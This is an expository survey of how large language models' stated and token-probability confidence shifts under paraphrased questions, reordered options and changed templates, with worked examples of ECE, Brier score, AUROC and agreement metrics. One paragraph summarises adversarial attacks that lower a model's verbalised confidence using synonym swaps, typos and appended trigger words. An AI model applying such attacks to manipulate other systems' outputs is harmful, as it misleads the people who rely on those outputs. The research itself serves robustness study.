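# Training large language models for stable confidence across paraphrased and reformatted prompts

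## Confidence, calibration and equivalent prompts

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its confidence in an answer is a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that the answer is right. People and software use that number to decide which answers to accept and which to check, but it also depends on the wording and format of the prompt. A model can give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, with a confidence of 0.9 in one case and 0.6 in the other. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question or changing the prompt's layout can have the same effect.

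Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, is one way to reduce this variation. Can it make confidence consistent across equivalent prompts without making it the same, and so uninformative, for every answer? And does more consistent confidence also match accuracy better?

### Two kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest year, and the model answers "Mercury". Verbalized confidence is a probability or confidence phrase that the model writes in its output, such as "Mercury, 85%". Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens, so the prompt doesn't have to ask for it. If the question had four options and Mercury was option B, this confidence would be the probability of the token "B", for example 0.54.

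Even for a single-letter answer, confidence can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the other three letters have a total probability of 0.18 and words such as "The" have the remaining 0.28. Confidence can then be the raw probability, 0.54, or the probability normalised over the valid letters, 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured both in small open models, and switching between them changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, with the models and prompts unchanged. For longer answers, the token probabilities must be combined. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes their geometric mean, so an answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √0.36 = 0.6, and long answers are not penalised for their length.

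Any model that outputs language can verbalize its confidence, even if its token probabilities are inaccessible, as *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) pointed out early. The model can write a number or a phrase. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, convert thirteen phrases to numbers with a fixed table that runs from 0.02 for "Almost No Chance" to 0.95 for "Almost Certain". In a hybrid method called P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer is true, and the probability of the token "True" is used as the confidence.

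It remains unclear whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are better calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that large models fine-tuned with human feedback could often state better-calibrated confidence than their token probabilities gave. Kim and Kang note that other comparisons favored token probabilities. Their own measurements suggest that results differ partly because the token probability of a fixed answer depends on the preceding text, so the choice of prompt can determine which kind of confidence looks better.

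### Calibration, worked on ten answers

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Take ten invented answers from one model.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The model is overconfident in both groups, by 10 points in the first and 20 in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it as

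$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is a group ("bin") of answers with similar confidence and $N$ is the number of answers. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Real confidences rarely fall on two tidy values, so somebody has to choose the bins, and the choice matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, scored a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) on 842 questions and got an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

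The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81; the two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.225. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. In the 90% group, where four of the five answers are right, stating 90% gives an average score of 0.17, while stating 80% would give 0.16.

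AUROC measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 ≈ 0.71. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average.

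The Brier score mixes both properties, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 pulls them apart:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy (0.025 for the ten answers). Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 60% (0.04). Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and equals 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the model had written 80% instead of 90%, and 40% instead of 60%, its ECE would fall to zero and its Brier score to 0.20, but its AUROC would stay at 0.71. A model that gave 60% confidence to all ten answers would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

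In practice, one confidence measure can have a better ECE than another but a worse Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated verbalized confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, using Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. Verbalized confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) but half the resolution, which gave it the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). A claim that a training method "improves calibration" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these metrics changed.

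### What counts as an equivalent prompt

Equivalent prompts ask for the same thing but differ in wording, option order or format. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if confidence is a belief about the world, it should depend only on what the question and answer mean, so two phrasings with the same meaning should get the same confidence.

The first kind of change is paraphrasing the question. For example, "Which planet has the shortest year?" becomes "Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?" The rewriting rules in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) include switching from active to passive voice, reordering clauses and shortening the question while keeping every constraint that identifies the answer. For multiple-choice items, the rules keep the options, their labels and their order fixed, which separates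 paraphrasing from the second kind of change, reordering the answer options. Moving Mercury from B to D doesn't change the question's meaning, but a different token now represents the answer, so anyone comparing token-probability confidence has to compare the probability of B before the move with the probability of D after it.

The third kind is changing the prompt template, the fixed text and layout around a question. New line breaks count, and so does moving the instruction to choose the best answer in front of the question. Template changes need a further split, because a template can hold two separate instructions:

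- The answering instruction tells the model how to answer. Xia and colleagues use ten variants, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question".
- The elicitation prompt asks the model to state its confidence and sets the scale. They use seven variants: three scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, 0 to 10), the words "confidence" and "certainty" in place of "probability", and two lists of phrases to choose from.

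*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) includes milder changes to how the model is asked for its confidence, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?" and "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?"

The distinction between the answering instruction and the confidence-elicitation prompt matters because they can act at different points. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the model first answers a multiple-choice question, and a separate message then asks for its confidence on a scale from 0% to 100%. Rewording that second message cannot change the answer or its token probability, which are already fixed. A prompt that requests a guess and a probability in one reply, like the one Kim and Kang use, can change the answer, its token probability and the stated confidence together. When a study varies "the prompt" without saying which part, readers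 cannot tell which of these could have changed. Xia and colleagues varied the parts separately and found that verbalized confidence changed more with the elicitation prompt than with the answering instruction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates a different pair, varying four answering instructions and thirty paraphrases of each question independently.

Whether two prompts are equivalent is sometimes a matter of judgement. Some rewriting rules in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* make the requested type of answer clearer near the start of the question. This may well make the question easier, and a model that answers the clearer version more accurately can reasonably be more confident in its answer. One of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five prompt variants adds information in the form of three worked examples. Another asks for step-by-step reasoning, which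 appeared to cut average accuracy on a set of science questions from 0.80 to 0.14. Nearly all of that drop occurred because the scoring program read the first character of each reply as the answer. When the researchers searched the same replies for the final answer, accuracy was 0.76.

### Same answer, different confidence

Answer consistency is how often the model gives the same answer across equivalent prompts. Confidence agreement is how close its confidence in the same answer stays across them. A model can have one without the other. For example, Xia and colleagues asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which element, named after figures of Greek mythology, has the symbol Ti, using their ten answering instructions. All ten answers meant the same thing, but the verbalized confidence was 1.00 under five of the instructions and 0.00 under the other five. The answer's sequence likelihood,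 a token-probability measure, ranged only from 0.79 to 1.00.

A model could also state the same confidence while changing its answer, for example by answering "Mercury" to one wording and "Venus" to its paraphrase, with 90% confidence both times. This is plausible, since *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites work that traces part of models' overconfidence to stated confidence that does not depend on the answer given. A model trained only to repeat its answers could still behave like the Mistral model, and one trained only to repeat its confidence could behave like the model in the planet example.

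To measure confidence agreement, which they call robustness, Xia and colleagues take a default prompt and keep only those other prompts whose answers mean the same as the default answer, with GPT-4o as the judge of meaning. They then compute

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Std}\bigl(\{c_{i,m}\}_{m \in I_i}\bigr),$$

where $c_{i,m}$ is the confidence in the answer to question $i$ under prompt $m$, and $I_i$ is the set of prompts kept for that question. If four prompts all yield "Mercury" with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the standard deviation is about 0.07 and the agreement 0.93. If a fifth prompt yields "Venus" at 0.3, that value drops out.

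The formula's agreement scores range only from 0.5 to 1, because confidences between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The Mistral model's 0.5 on the Ti question is therefore the lowest possible score. The average can also hide a minority of bad cases. The strict definition behind the formula requires that the confidences for any two equivalent prompts differ by no more than some tolerance ε. Meeting it guarantees an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2, or 0.95 for a tolerance of 0.1, but an agreement of 0.95 does not guarantee that the definition is met. For example, the average is 0.95 if ninety of a hundred questions have perfectly steady confidence and the other ten flip between 0 and 1.

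The researchers kept only the prompts that left the answer unchanged. On average, they kept 86% of prompts on SciQ (science questions) and 88% on TriviaQA (trivia), but only 64% on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. A high agreement score on PopQA therefore describes only the prompts that passed this filter, and it needs to be reported with the share of prompts kept, which is itself a measure of answer consistency.

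### Sensitivity

Steady confidence is worth little if it stays steady when the answer changes. Sensitivity is how far confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. In the definition of Xia and colleagues, a method of estimating confidence is sensitive if answers with different meanings always receive confidences more than ε apart. To score this they fix one prompt, sample ten answers to each question, sort them into groups by meaning, and take the largest group $L_i$ and the smallest $S_i$:

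$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\Delta(L_i, S_i) - \Delta(L_i, L_i)\bigr|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs drawn from the two groups. The second term subtracts the variation that exists anyway among answers with the same meaning. If seven samples are "Mercury" at 0.9 and three are "Venus" at 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.5; if "Venus" also gets 0.9, it is 0.

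Neither formula uses correctness labels, which makes them easy to apply but means that a model can score high on sensitivity while being confident in wrong answers. One of the paper's examples asks which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters assigned a stated confidence of 1.00 to the wrong answer, "convex", and 0.00 to the right answer, "concave". Its sensitivity on that question is 1.00, the highest possible score. Detecting the reversal requires a score that uses correctness labels, such as AUROC or the Brier score.

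### Acting on a threshold

Variation in confidence matters more when programs act on the number, as they increasingly do, than when people only read it. In the simplest design that *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a controller compares the confidence with a threshold and then answers directly, requests verification or abstains. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point about chains of models that act on each other's output, where confidence determines whether to act, ask the user or stop.

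With a threshold of 0.75, the four confidences in "Mercury" above lead to three direct answers and one request for verification, although the prompts differ only in wording. For the Ti question, any threshold between 0 and 1 accepts the answer under half of the instructions and rejects it under the other half. Averages over many questions can look fine despite this inconsistency.

A threshold may also fail to carry over from one elicitation prompt to another. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and, separately, for a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, and at 90% the expected score is 0.7 points. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they gave a confidence of 90 or more.

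## How much confidence changes when a prompt is reworded

Measurements on models not trained for confidence agreement seem to contradict each other. When Xia and colleagues reworded the answering instruction, verbalized confidence barely changed. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, rewording the request for confidence moved as many as 9% of answers across a decision threshold. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in study design. Some studies hold the answer fixed while others let it change, they reword different parts of the prompt, and some report averages while others count changed decisions. Confidence may also look stable because models write nearly the same high number whatever the question.

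### Rewording the answering instruction

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models from five families. They used 1,000 test questions from each of four open-ended sets: SciQ, TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. They kept the wording of each question fixed, tried ten variants of the answering instruction, and measured both answers and confidence. The models always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause the variation.

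The table shows six of the ten methods, with ranges covering the four question sets. Agreement is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence in the same answer.

| Method | Where the number comes from | Agreement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model writes it in reply to a second message | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled to fit correctness labels | 0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
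| P(IK) | A probe that reads only the question | 0.96–0.98 | 0.00 |
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94–0.95 | 0.16–0.20 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.93–0.95 | 0.18–0.28 |
| SAPLMA | A probe that reads the last token of the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.10–0.23 |

Verbalized confidence averaged 0.986, which means a typical standard deviation of only 0.014. Xia and colleagues suggest that it varies so little because a separate message asks for the confidence. If the answer is the same, that message is nearly the same too, whatever instruction came before it. This can't be the full explanation, because P(True) also comes from a follow-up question about a finished answer, and it varied more.

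A question whose confidence is split evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average standard deviation of 0.014 allows such flips on at most 2.8% of questions. They do occur, and which method fails depends on the question. Verbalized confidence failed in the titanium example, while P(True) failed when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was asked about the electrode where oxidation occurs. The model answered "the anode" under all ten instructions and wrote 95% every time, but its P(True) was 1.00 under five instructions and 0.00 under the other five.

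### Rewording the request for confidence

Xia and colleagues then changed only the elicitation prompt, using seven variants. Agreement in verbalized confidence fell on every question set, to between 0.895 and 0.928, with an average of 0.913. The typical standard deviation rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087.

Some of that increase may come from converting the replies to numbers, since two of the seven variants ask for a phrase. A hypothetical model that writes 100% for every numeric request and picks "Very Good Chance" from both lists of phrases would have an agreement of 0.91, almost exactly the measured average, because the conversion table gives that phrase 0.80. This would happen even if the model's underlying confidence never changed. Consistent with this explanation, confidence correlated more closely across changes of scale or wording than between numbers and phrases. Larger models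 were steadier, while models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had particular trouble when the phrases came as a lettered list.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* isolates the effect of the elicitation prompt more strictly by keeping the answers fixed. The researchers took 99 TriviaQA questions and the answers that two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, had already given. They asked each model for the probability that its answer was correct, then asked again with a paraphrase that used a scale from 0 to 100, and with a prompt for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The paper calls the original score P(True), but the model writes it as a number, so all three scores are verbalized confidence.

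| Model | New request | Average shift | Moved by 0.2 or more | Crossed the 0.8 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being wrong | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being wrong | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

Between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers crossed the threshold, too few to rank the prompts or the models. The paraphrase also raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927, but each model made only eight or nine errors, so a few answers could account for either change.

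These shifts are not large on the scale that gave an agreement of 0.986. The standard deviation of two confidences is half the difference between them, so average shifts of 0.043 to 0.084 correspond to agreement scores of about 0.98 to 0.96, which are robust by the standard of Xia and colleagues. Even so, a program that accepts answers above 0.8 changes its decision on one answer in 11 to 25. The number of changed decisions depends on how many answers lie near the threshold as well as on how far confidence moves, and DeepSeek's original scores averaged 0.776, just below the threshold.

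Karmakar and Chatterjee measured answers, token-probability confidence and verbalized confidence in small open models, with 500 examples for each combination of model, dataset and prompt variant. In a follow-up message, they asked for confidence as either a decimal or a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard ten-option questions, verbalized confidence exceeded accuracy by a wide margin under both requests. Switching requests changed that margin by 0.5 to 9 points for four of the five main models. The margin for the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, went from 60 points to 32, but only one of its prompt variants produced enough readable replies to the percentage request. These margins are averages over hundreds of questions, so rises and falls in confidence on individual questions could cancel out, and the margins don't measure whether confidence on each question stayed the same.

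In the same audit, the answering prompt affected whether Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence at all, even though the request for confidence came in a separate message. Under one answering prompt, the model gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the examples in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Under three other prompts, it did so for between 94% and 99%. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the 0.2% to 32%. Averages of confidence scores don't capture this kind of failure.

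Some rewordings add information without changing the question. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) added payoffs to the prompt (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), along with five principles about truthfulness and evidence. These additions don't change the chance that a given answer is right, so ideally they wouldn't change the model's confidence in it. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.104 and a Brier score of 0.186 under this prompt, against 0.172 and 0.218 for a baseline that ranked answers by verbalized confidence. These differences suggest that the surrounding text affects stated confidence. They don't show how far confidence in any one answer moved, because both scores cover whole question sets and the answers could change too.

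### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing a question often changes a model's answer, even when accuracy hardly changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured answers, not confidence, for thirteen models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded those that shared at least 80% of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators read about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases. As in the work of Xia and colleagues, the models answered without random sampling.

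Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across paraphrases for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. For example, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% on the original wording and 52.7% by majority vote. However, the two results differed for 16.5% of questions, and 30.8% of paraphrase sets contained a conflict. These rates may understate how often the factual answers changed, because those answers were graded only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as the same result.

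Agreement scores cover only the prompts where rewording leaves the answer unchanged, so they leave out the cases where it changes. Xia and colleagues had to drop 30% of the Natural Questions prompts for this reason, even though they changed only the instruction. Studies that compare confidence before and after paraphrasing without checking the answers combine two effects, a change of answer and a change of confidence in the same answer.

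Confidence changes most when researchers look for the worst wording. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) presents programs that search for prompt changes that lower verbalized confidence. One removes each word in turn, notes how far confidence falls, and then replaces the most influential words with synonyms while keeping the text similar to the original. Others introduce typos or append a string of trigger words. The attacks, aimed mainly at Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, lowered average confidence by up to 30%, and in the most extreme setting they changed every answer that had been right. These results are evidence of how far confidence can be pushed, but they don't estimate how much it changes when a user happens to phrase a question differently.

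### Confidence near the top of the scale

A model that ignored the question and wrote 90%, 95% or 100% at random would have an average agreement of about 0.96 over ten prompts, while one that drew its numbers at random from the whole scale would score only about 0.73. Any model that uses a narrow part of the scale can therefore easily reach high agreement, so interpreting a high score requires knowing how narrow the model's range is in practice.

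Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured how much confidence changes when a prompt is reworded. They tested six models on three sets of questions covering general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. They asked each model for an answer and an integer confidence between two stated bounds, usually 0 and 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values.

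| Model | Accuracy | Most frequent value | Share of the top three values | Width of the middle 90% of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 95 (42% of reports) | 85% | 12.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 100 (68%) | 92% | 6.9 points |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 76% | 90 (36%) | 78% | 10.5 points |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 72% | 90 (39%) | 82% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 95 (51%) | 89% | 9.1 points |
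| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 100 (56%) | 90% | 7.8 points |

The most frequent values are 90, 95 and 100, so the middle 90% of reports must lie close to the top of the scale. The questions were too hard to justify such high confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it wrote 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those where it wrote 95.

Models' verbalized confidence does not seem to drop much on harder questions. On MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time, but adding the reported overconfidence to these accuracies puts their average verbalized confidence at roughly 83% to 98%. Xia and colleagues' scores for verbalized confidence allow a similar estimate. If each model's confidence is nearly constant and too high, the ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the square of that gap plus accuracy times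 one minus accuracy. On PopQA, the ECE of 0.61 and Brier score of 0.59 imply an accuracy of about 32% and a confidence of about 93%. On SciQ, the ECE of 0.15 and Brier score of 0.17 imply 82% and 97%. The implied 50-point difference in accuracy matches the gap of nearly 50% that the paper reports between the two sets. The estimate is rough because it treats eleven models as one, but it suggests that confidence was only a few points lower on PopQA than on SciQ, while accuracy was 50 points lower.

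Platt scaling tests more cleanly whether a narrow range raises agreement by itself. It passes the sequence likelihood through a fixed curve fitted to correctness labels. For the titanium question, likelihoods between 0.79 and 1.00 became confidences between 0.68 and 0.73. Over the four question sets, agreement rose from 0.94–0.95 to 0.99, while AUROC did not change on any of them because the curve keeps the answers in the same order. Sensitivity fell from 0.16–0.20 to 0.03–0.05, and the higher agreement came entirely from compressing the confidences into a narrower range. Verbalized confidence also has high agreement and very low sensitivity. GPT-4o is an exception, as its verbalized confidence was more sensitive than the average (0.109 against 0.057) and agreed less across prompts (0.962 against 0.986).

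The ceiling explanation has limits, however. The measured 0.986 is higher than the 0.96 for the model that picks randomly among three top values, so real models either repeat one number more often or respond consistently to the question. Near-identical follow-up messages would also produce high agreement, wherever the numbers fell on the scale. And confidence does not always stay high, as the titanium case shows. Dai and Wang did not measure agreement across equivalent prompts, so the link between their clusters and the stability that Xia and colleagues found is still an inference, though a well-supported one.

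A preference for particular numbers could also help explain why changing the elicitation prompt does more damage than changing the answering instruction. Dai and Wang raised the lower bound of the scale from 0 to 60 and kept the upper bound at 100. The reports stayed bunched near 100, so the share of the range covered by the middle 90% fell from 12.4% to 7.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 7.8% to 3.1% for Qwen3-30B. If the models had adapted to the new bounds, that share would have stayed the same. A written 95 means a confidence of 0.95 on the first scale and 0.875 on the second, so a habit of writing the same number can keep confidence steady on one scale but shift it when the scale changes. With the unusual bounds 3 and 38, up to 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range.

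Confidence given on a scale from 0 to 20 also separated right from wrong answers better than confidence given on a scale from 0 to 100, after adjusting for how well each model did on the questions. This held for all seven models that Dai and Wang tested on both scales, including an additional Llama model. They tested two further rewordings only on GPT-5.2 with general-knowledge questions. Asking the model to act as a careful forecaster made a negligible difference, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale lowered the separation score slightly.

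Even when confidence reports are bunched together, the differences between them can be informative. On the 0–100 scale the six models' AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so the difference between 90 and 100 helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Small shifts are therefore more serious than they appear from an agreement score. The average shifts of 4 to 8 points for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 would be comparable to the width of the band that held most reports from the models in Dai and Wang, which was 7 to 12 points. A more informative measure would divide the variation across prompts by the variation across questions. A standard deviation of 0.014 across prompts is small if confidence varies by 0.20 from question to question, but large if it varies by 0.03.

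## Whether agreement between prompts implies calibration

Agreement and calibration are separate properties. A model can be well calibrated under each of two prompt templates and still give different confidence on half the questions. It can also give the same confidence under every prompt and be far too confident. The Brier score connects the two, because replacing different confidences in the same answer with their average always improves it. That improvement can be tiny, and ECE can get worse.

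### Why confidence should not depend on wording

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* models confidence as the belief of an ideal agent that is unsure which of many possible worlds it is in. In each world, exactly one answer to a question is correct. The agent's confidence in "Mercury" is the total probability of the worlds where Mercury is correct. A paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original in every world, so the same worlds count and the confidence must be the same:

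$$c(x, y) = c(x', y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent prompts and $y$ is the answer.

A model's confidence in an answer can be read as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is right. If the model prices the contract at $0.90 under one wording of the question and $0.60 under another, a trader can buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one and keep $0.30 whether or not the answer is right. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, cite a 1991 result by Nau and McCardle that extends this to markets, where traders must agree on the probability of every outcome that affects payoffs, or a third party can profit from them without risk.

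The equation has the same $y$ on both sides, so it applies only when the answer is the same. Suppose a model answers "Mercury" to one wording and "Venus" to its paraphrase. At most one answer can be right, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and a model with 0.9 confidence in Mercury should have at most 0.1 in Venus. Equal confidence would be coherent only at 0.5 or below. An ideal agent would never give different answers, because it would choose the most probable answer under both wordings. Faghih and colleagues found in their paraphrase measurements that language models often do.

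Forcing a true claim and a false one to have the same confidence does harm. If the model gives the true claim, Mercury, a confidence of 0.9 and the false claim, Venus, 0.2, the average Brier score (lower is better) is (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025. Moving both to the midpoint, 0.55, would raise it to 0.2525.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* tests invariance by sampling sixteen answers to each of two paraphrases and comparing the highest confidence under each, without requiring the answers to match. A model that went from "Mercury" at 0.9 to "Venus" at 0.9 would pass. Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only prompts that lead to the same answer.

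The invariance argument also does not depend on which answer is right. An agent that is certain of something false meets the invariance requirement if it is equally certain under every wording.

### What disagreement costs

Take one question and one answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose $M$ equivalent prompts produce confidences $c_1, \dots, c_M$ in that answer, with mean $\bar c$. Then

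$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(c_m - y)^2 = (\bar c - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(c_m - \bar c)^2.$$

The left side is the average Brier score over the prompts, which is the expected score for a user who picks one of them at random. The right side is the Brier score of the mean confidence plus the variance of the confidence across prompts. The identity follows from writing $c_m - y$ as $(c_m - \bar c) + (\bar c - y)$ and squaring it. The cross terms cancel in the sum because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

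For confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 0.0125.

| Answer | Average Brier score over the four prompts | Brier score of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.075 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |
| Wrong | 0.575 | 0.5625 | 0.0125 |

When every prompt gives a confidence of 0.75, the score improves by 0.0125 whether the answer is right or wrong. The improvement is therefore easy to measure without knowing the right answer. But agreement does not correct confidence in a wrong answer, which still scores 0.5 worse than a right one.

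The gain also depends on agreeing at the mean. If answers like this one are right half the time, the four differing confidences have an expected Brier score of 0.325. Agreement at their mean, 0.75, lowers the score to 0.3125, but agreement at the highest of the four, 0.9, raises it to 0.41.

The mean also does not always beat the best single prompt. The identity compares it only with the average over prompts. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* provides an example with two confidence scores in place of two prompts. It averages each model's verbalized confidence with the share of three further sampled answers that matched its original answer. Both scores concern the same answer, so the identity applies. For Claude Sonnet 5, the Brier scores were 0.049 for verbalized confidence and 0.148 for the matching share, an average of about 0.099. The combined score's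 was 0.069, better than that average but worse than verbalized confidence alone. For DeepSeek Flash, the combined score's was 0.040, slightly better than either part (0.042 and 0.057), but the confidence interval for the improvement over verbalized confidence included zero.

The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement between prompts raises the Brier score of real models. When Xia and colleagues changed the elicitation prompt on PopQA, the agreement score of verbalized confidence was 0.895, so the standard deviation averaged 0.105. The average variance is at least the square of that, 0.011, and at most 0.5 × 0.105 ≈ 0.053, since no standard deviation can exceed 0.5. Replacing every confidence with its mean across prompts would therefore lower the Brier score by between 0.011 and 0.053. When they changed the answering instruction, agreement was 0.984, and the same calculation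 gives a reduction of at most 0.008.

Overconfidence raises the Brier score far more on the same questions. The ECE on those questions was 0.61, so if confidence is nearly constant, overconfidence adds about 0.61² ≈ 0.37 to the score. Perfect agreement between prompts would remove almost none of that.

### Two calibrated templates that disagree

Suppose a model gives the same answers under two prompt templates, A and B, but with different confidences. The questions fall into four groups of equal size.

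| Group | Confidence under A | Confidence under B | Accuracy | Mean of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Template A gives a confidence of 0.8 in groups 1 and 2, where accuracy averages 0.8, and 0.6 in groups 3 and 4, where it averages 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Template B gives 0.8 in groups 1 and 3 and 0.6 in groups 2 and 4, and its ECE is zero for the same reason. Yet the templates differ by 0.2 on half the questions, and a program with a confidence threshold of 0.75 would make different decisions on all of those depending on the template.

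Two prompt templates can give different confidence for the same question and both be calibrated, because each reflects only part of the available evidence. Confidence under template A might depend on how familiar the topic is, and confidence under template B on how specific the question is. Each confidence score matches the average accuracy of the questions that receive it, and ECE checks only that average.

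Each template has a Brier score of 0.200. Averaging the two confidences lowers the score to 0.195. The reduction of 0.005 equals the average variance across templates, which is 0.01 on half the questions and zero on the rest. But averaging also raises the ECE from 0 to 0.05. Where both templates give 0.8, the average is also 0.8, but accuracy is 0.9 because two different pieces of evidence agree. The average is too high in group 4 for the same reason.

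This outcome is general. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, which for a yes-or-no event means that the averaged forecasts stay too close to the event's overall rate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the usual goal in forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, and credits Hora (2004) with a similar proof for continuous quantities.

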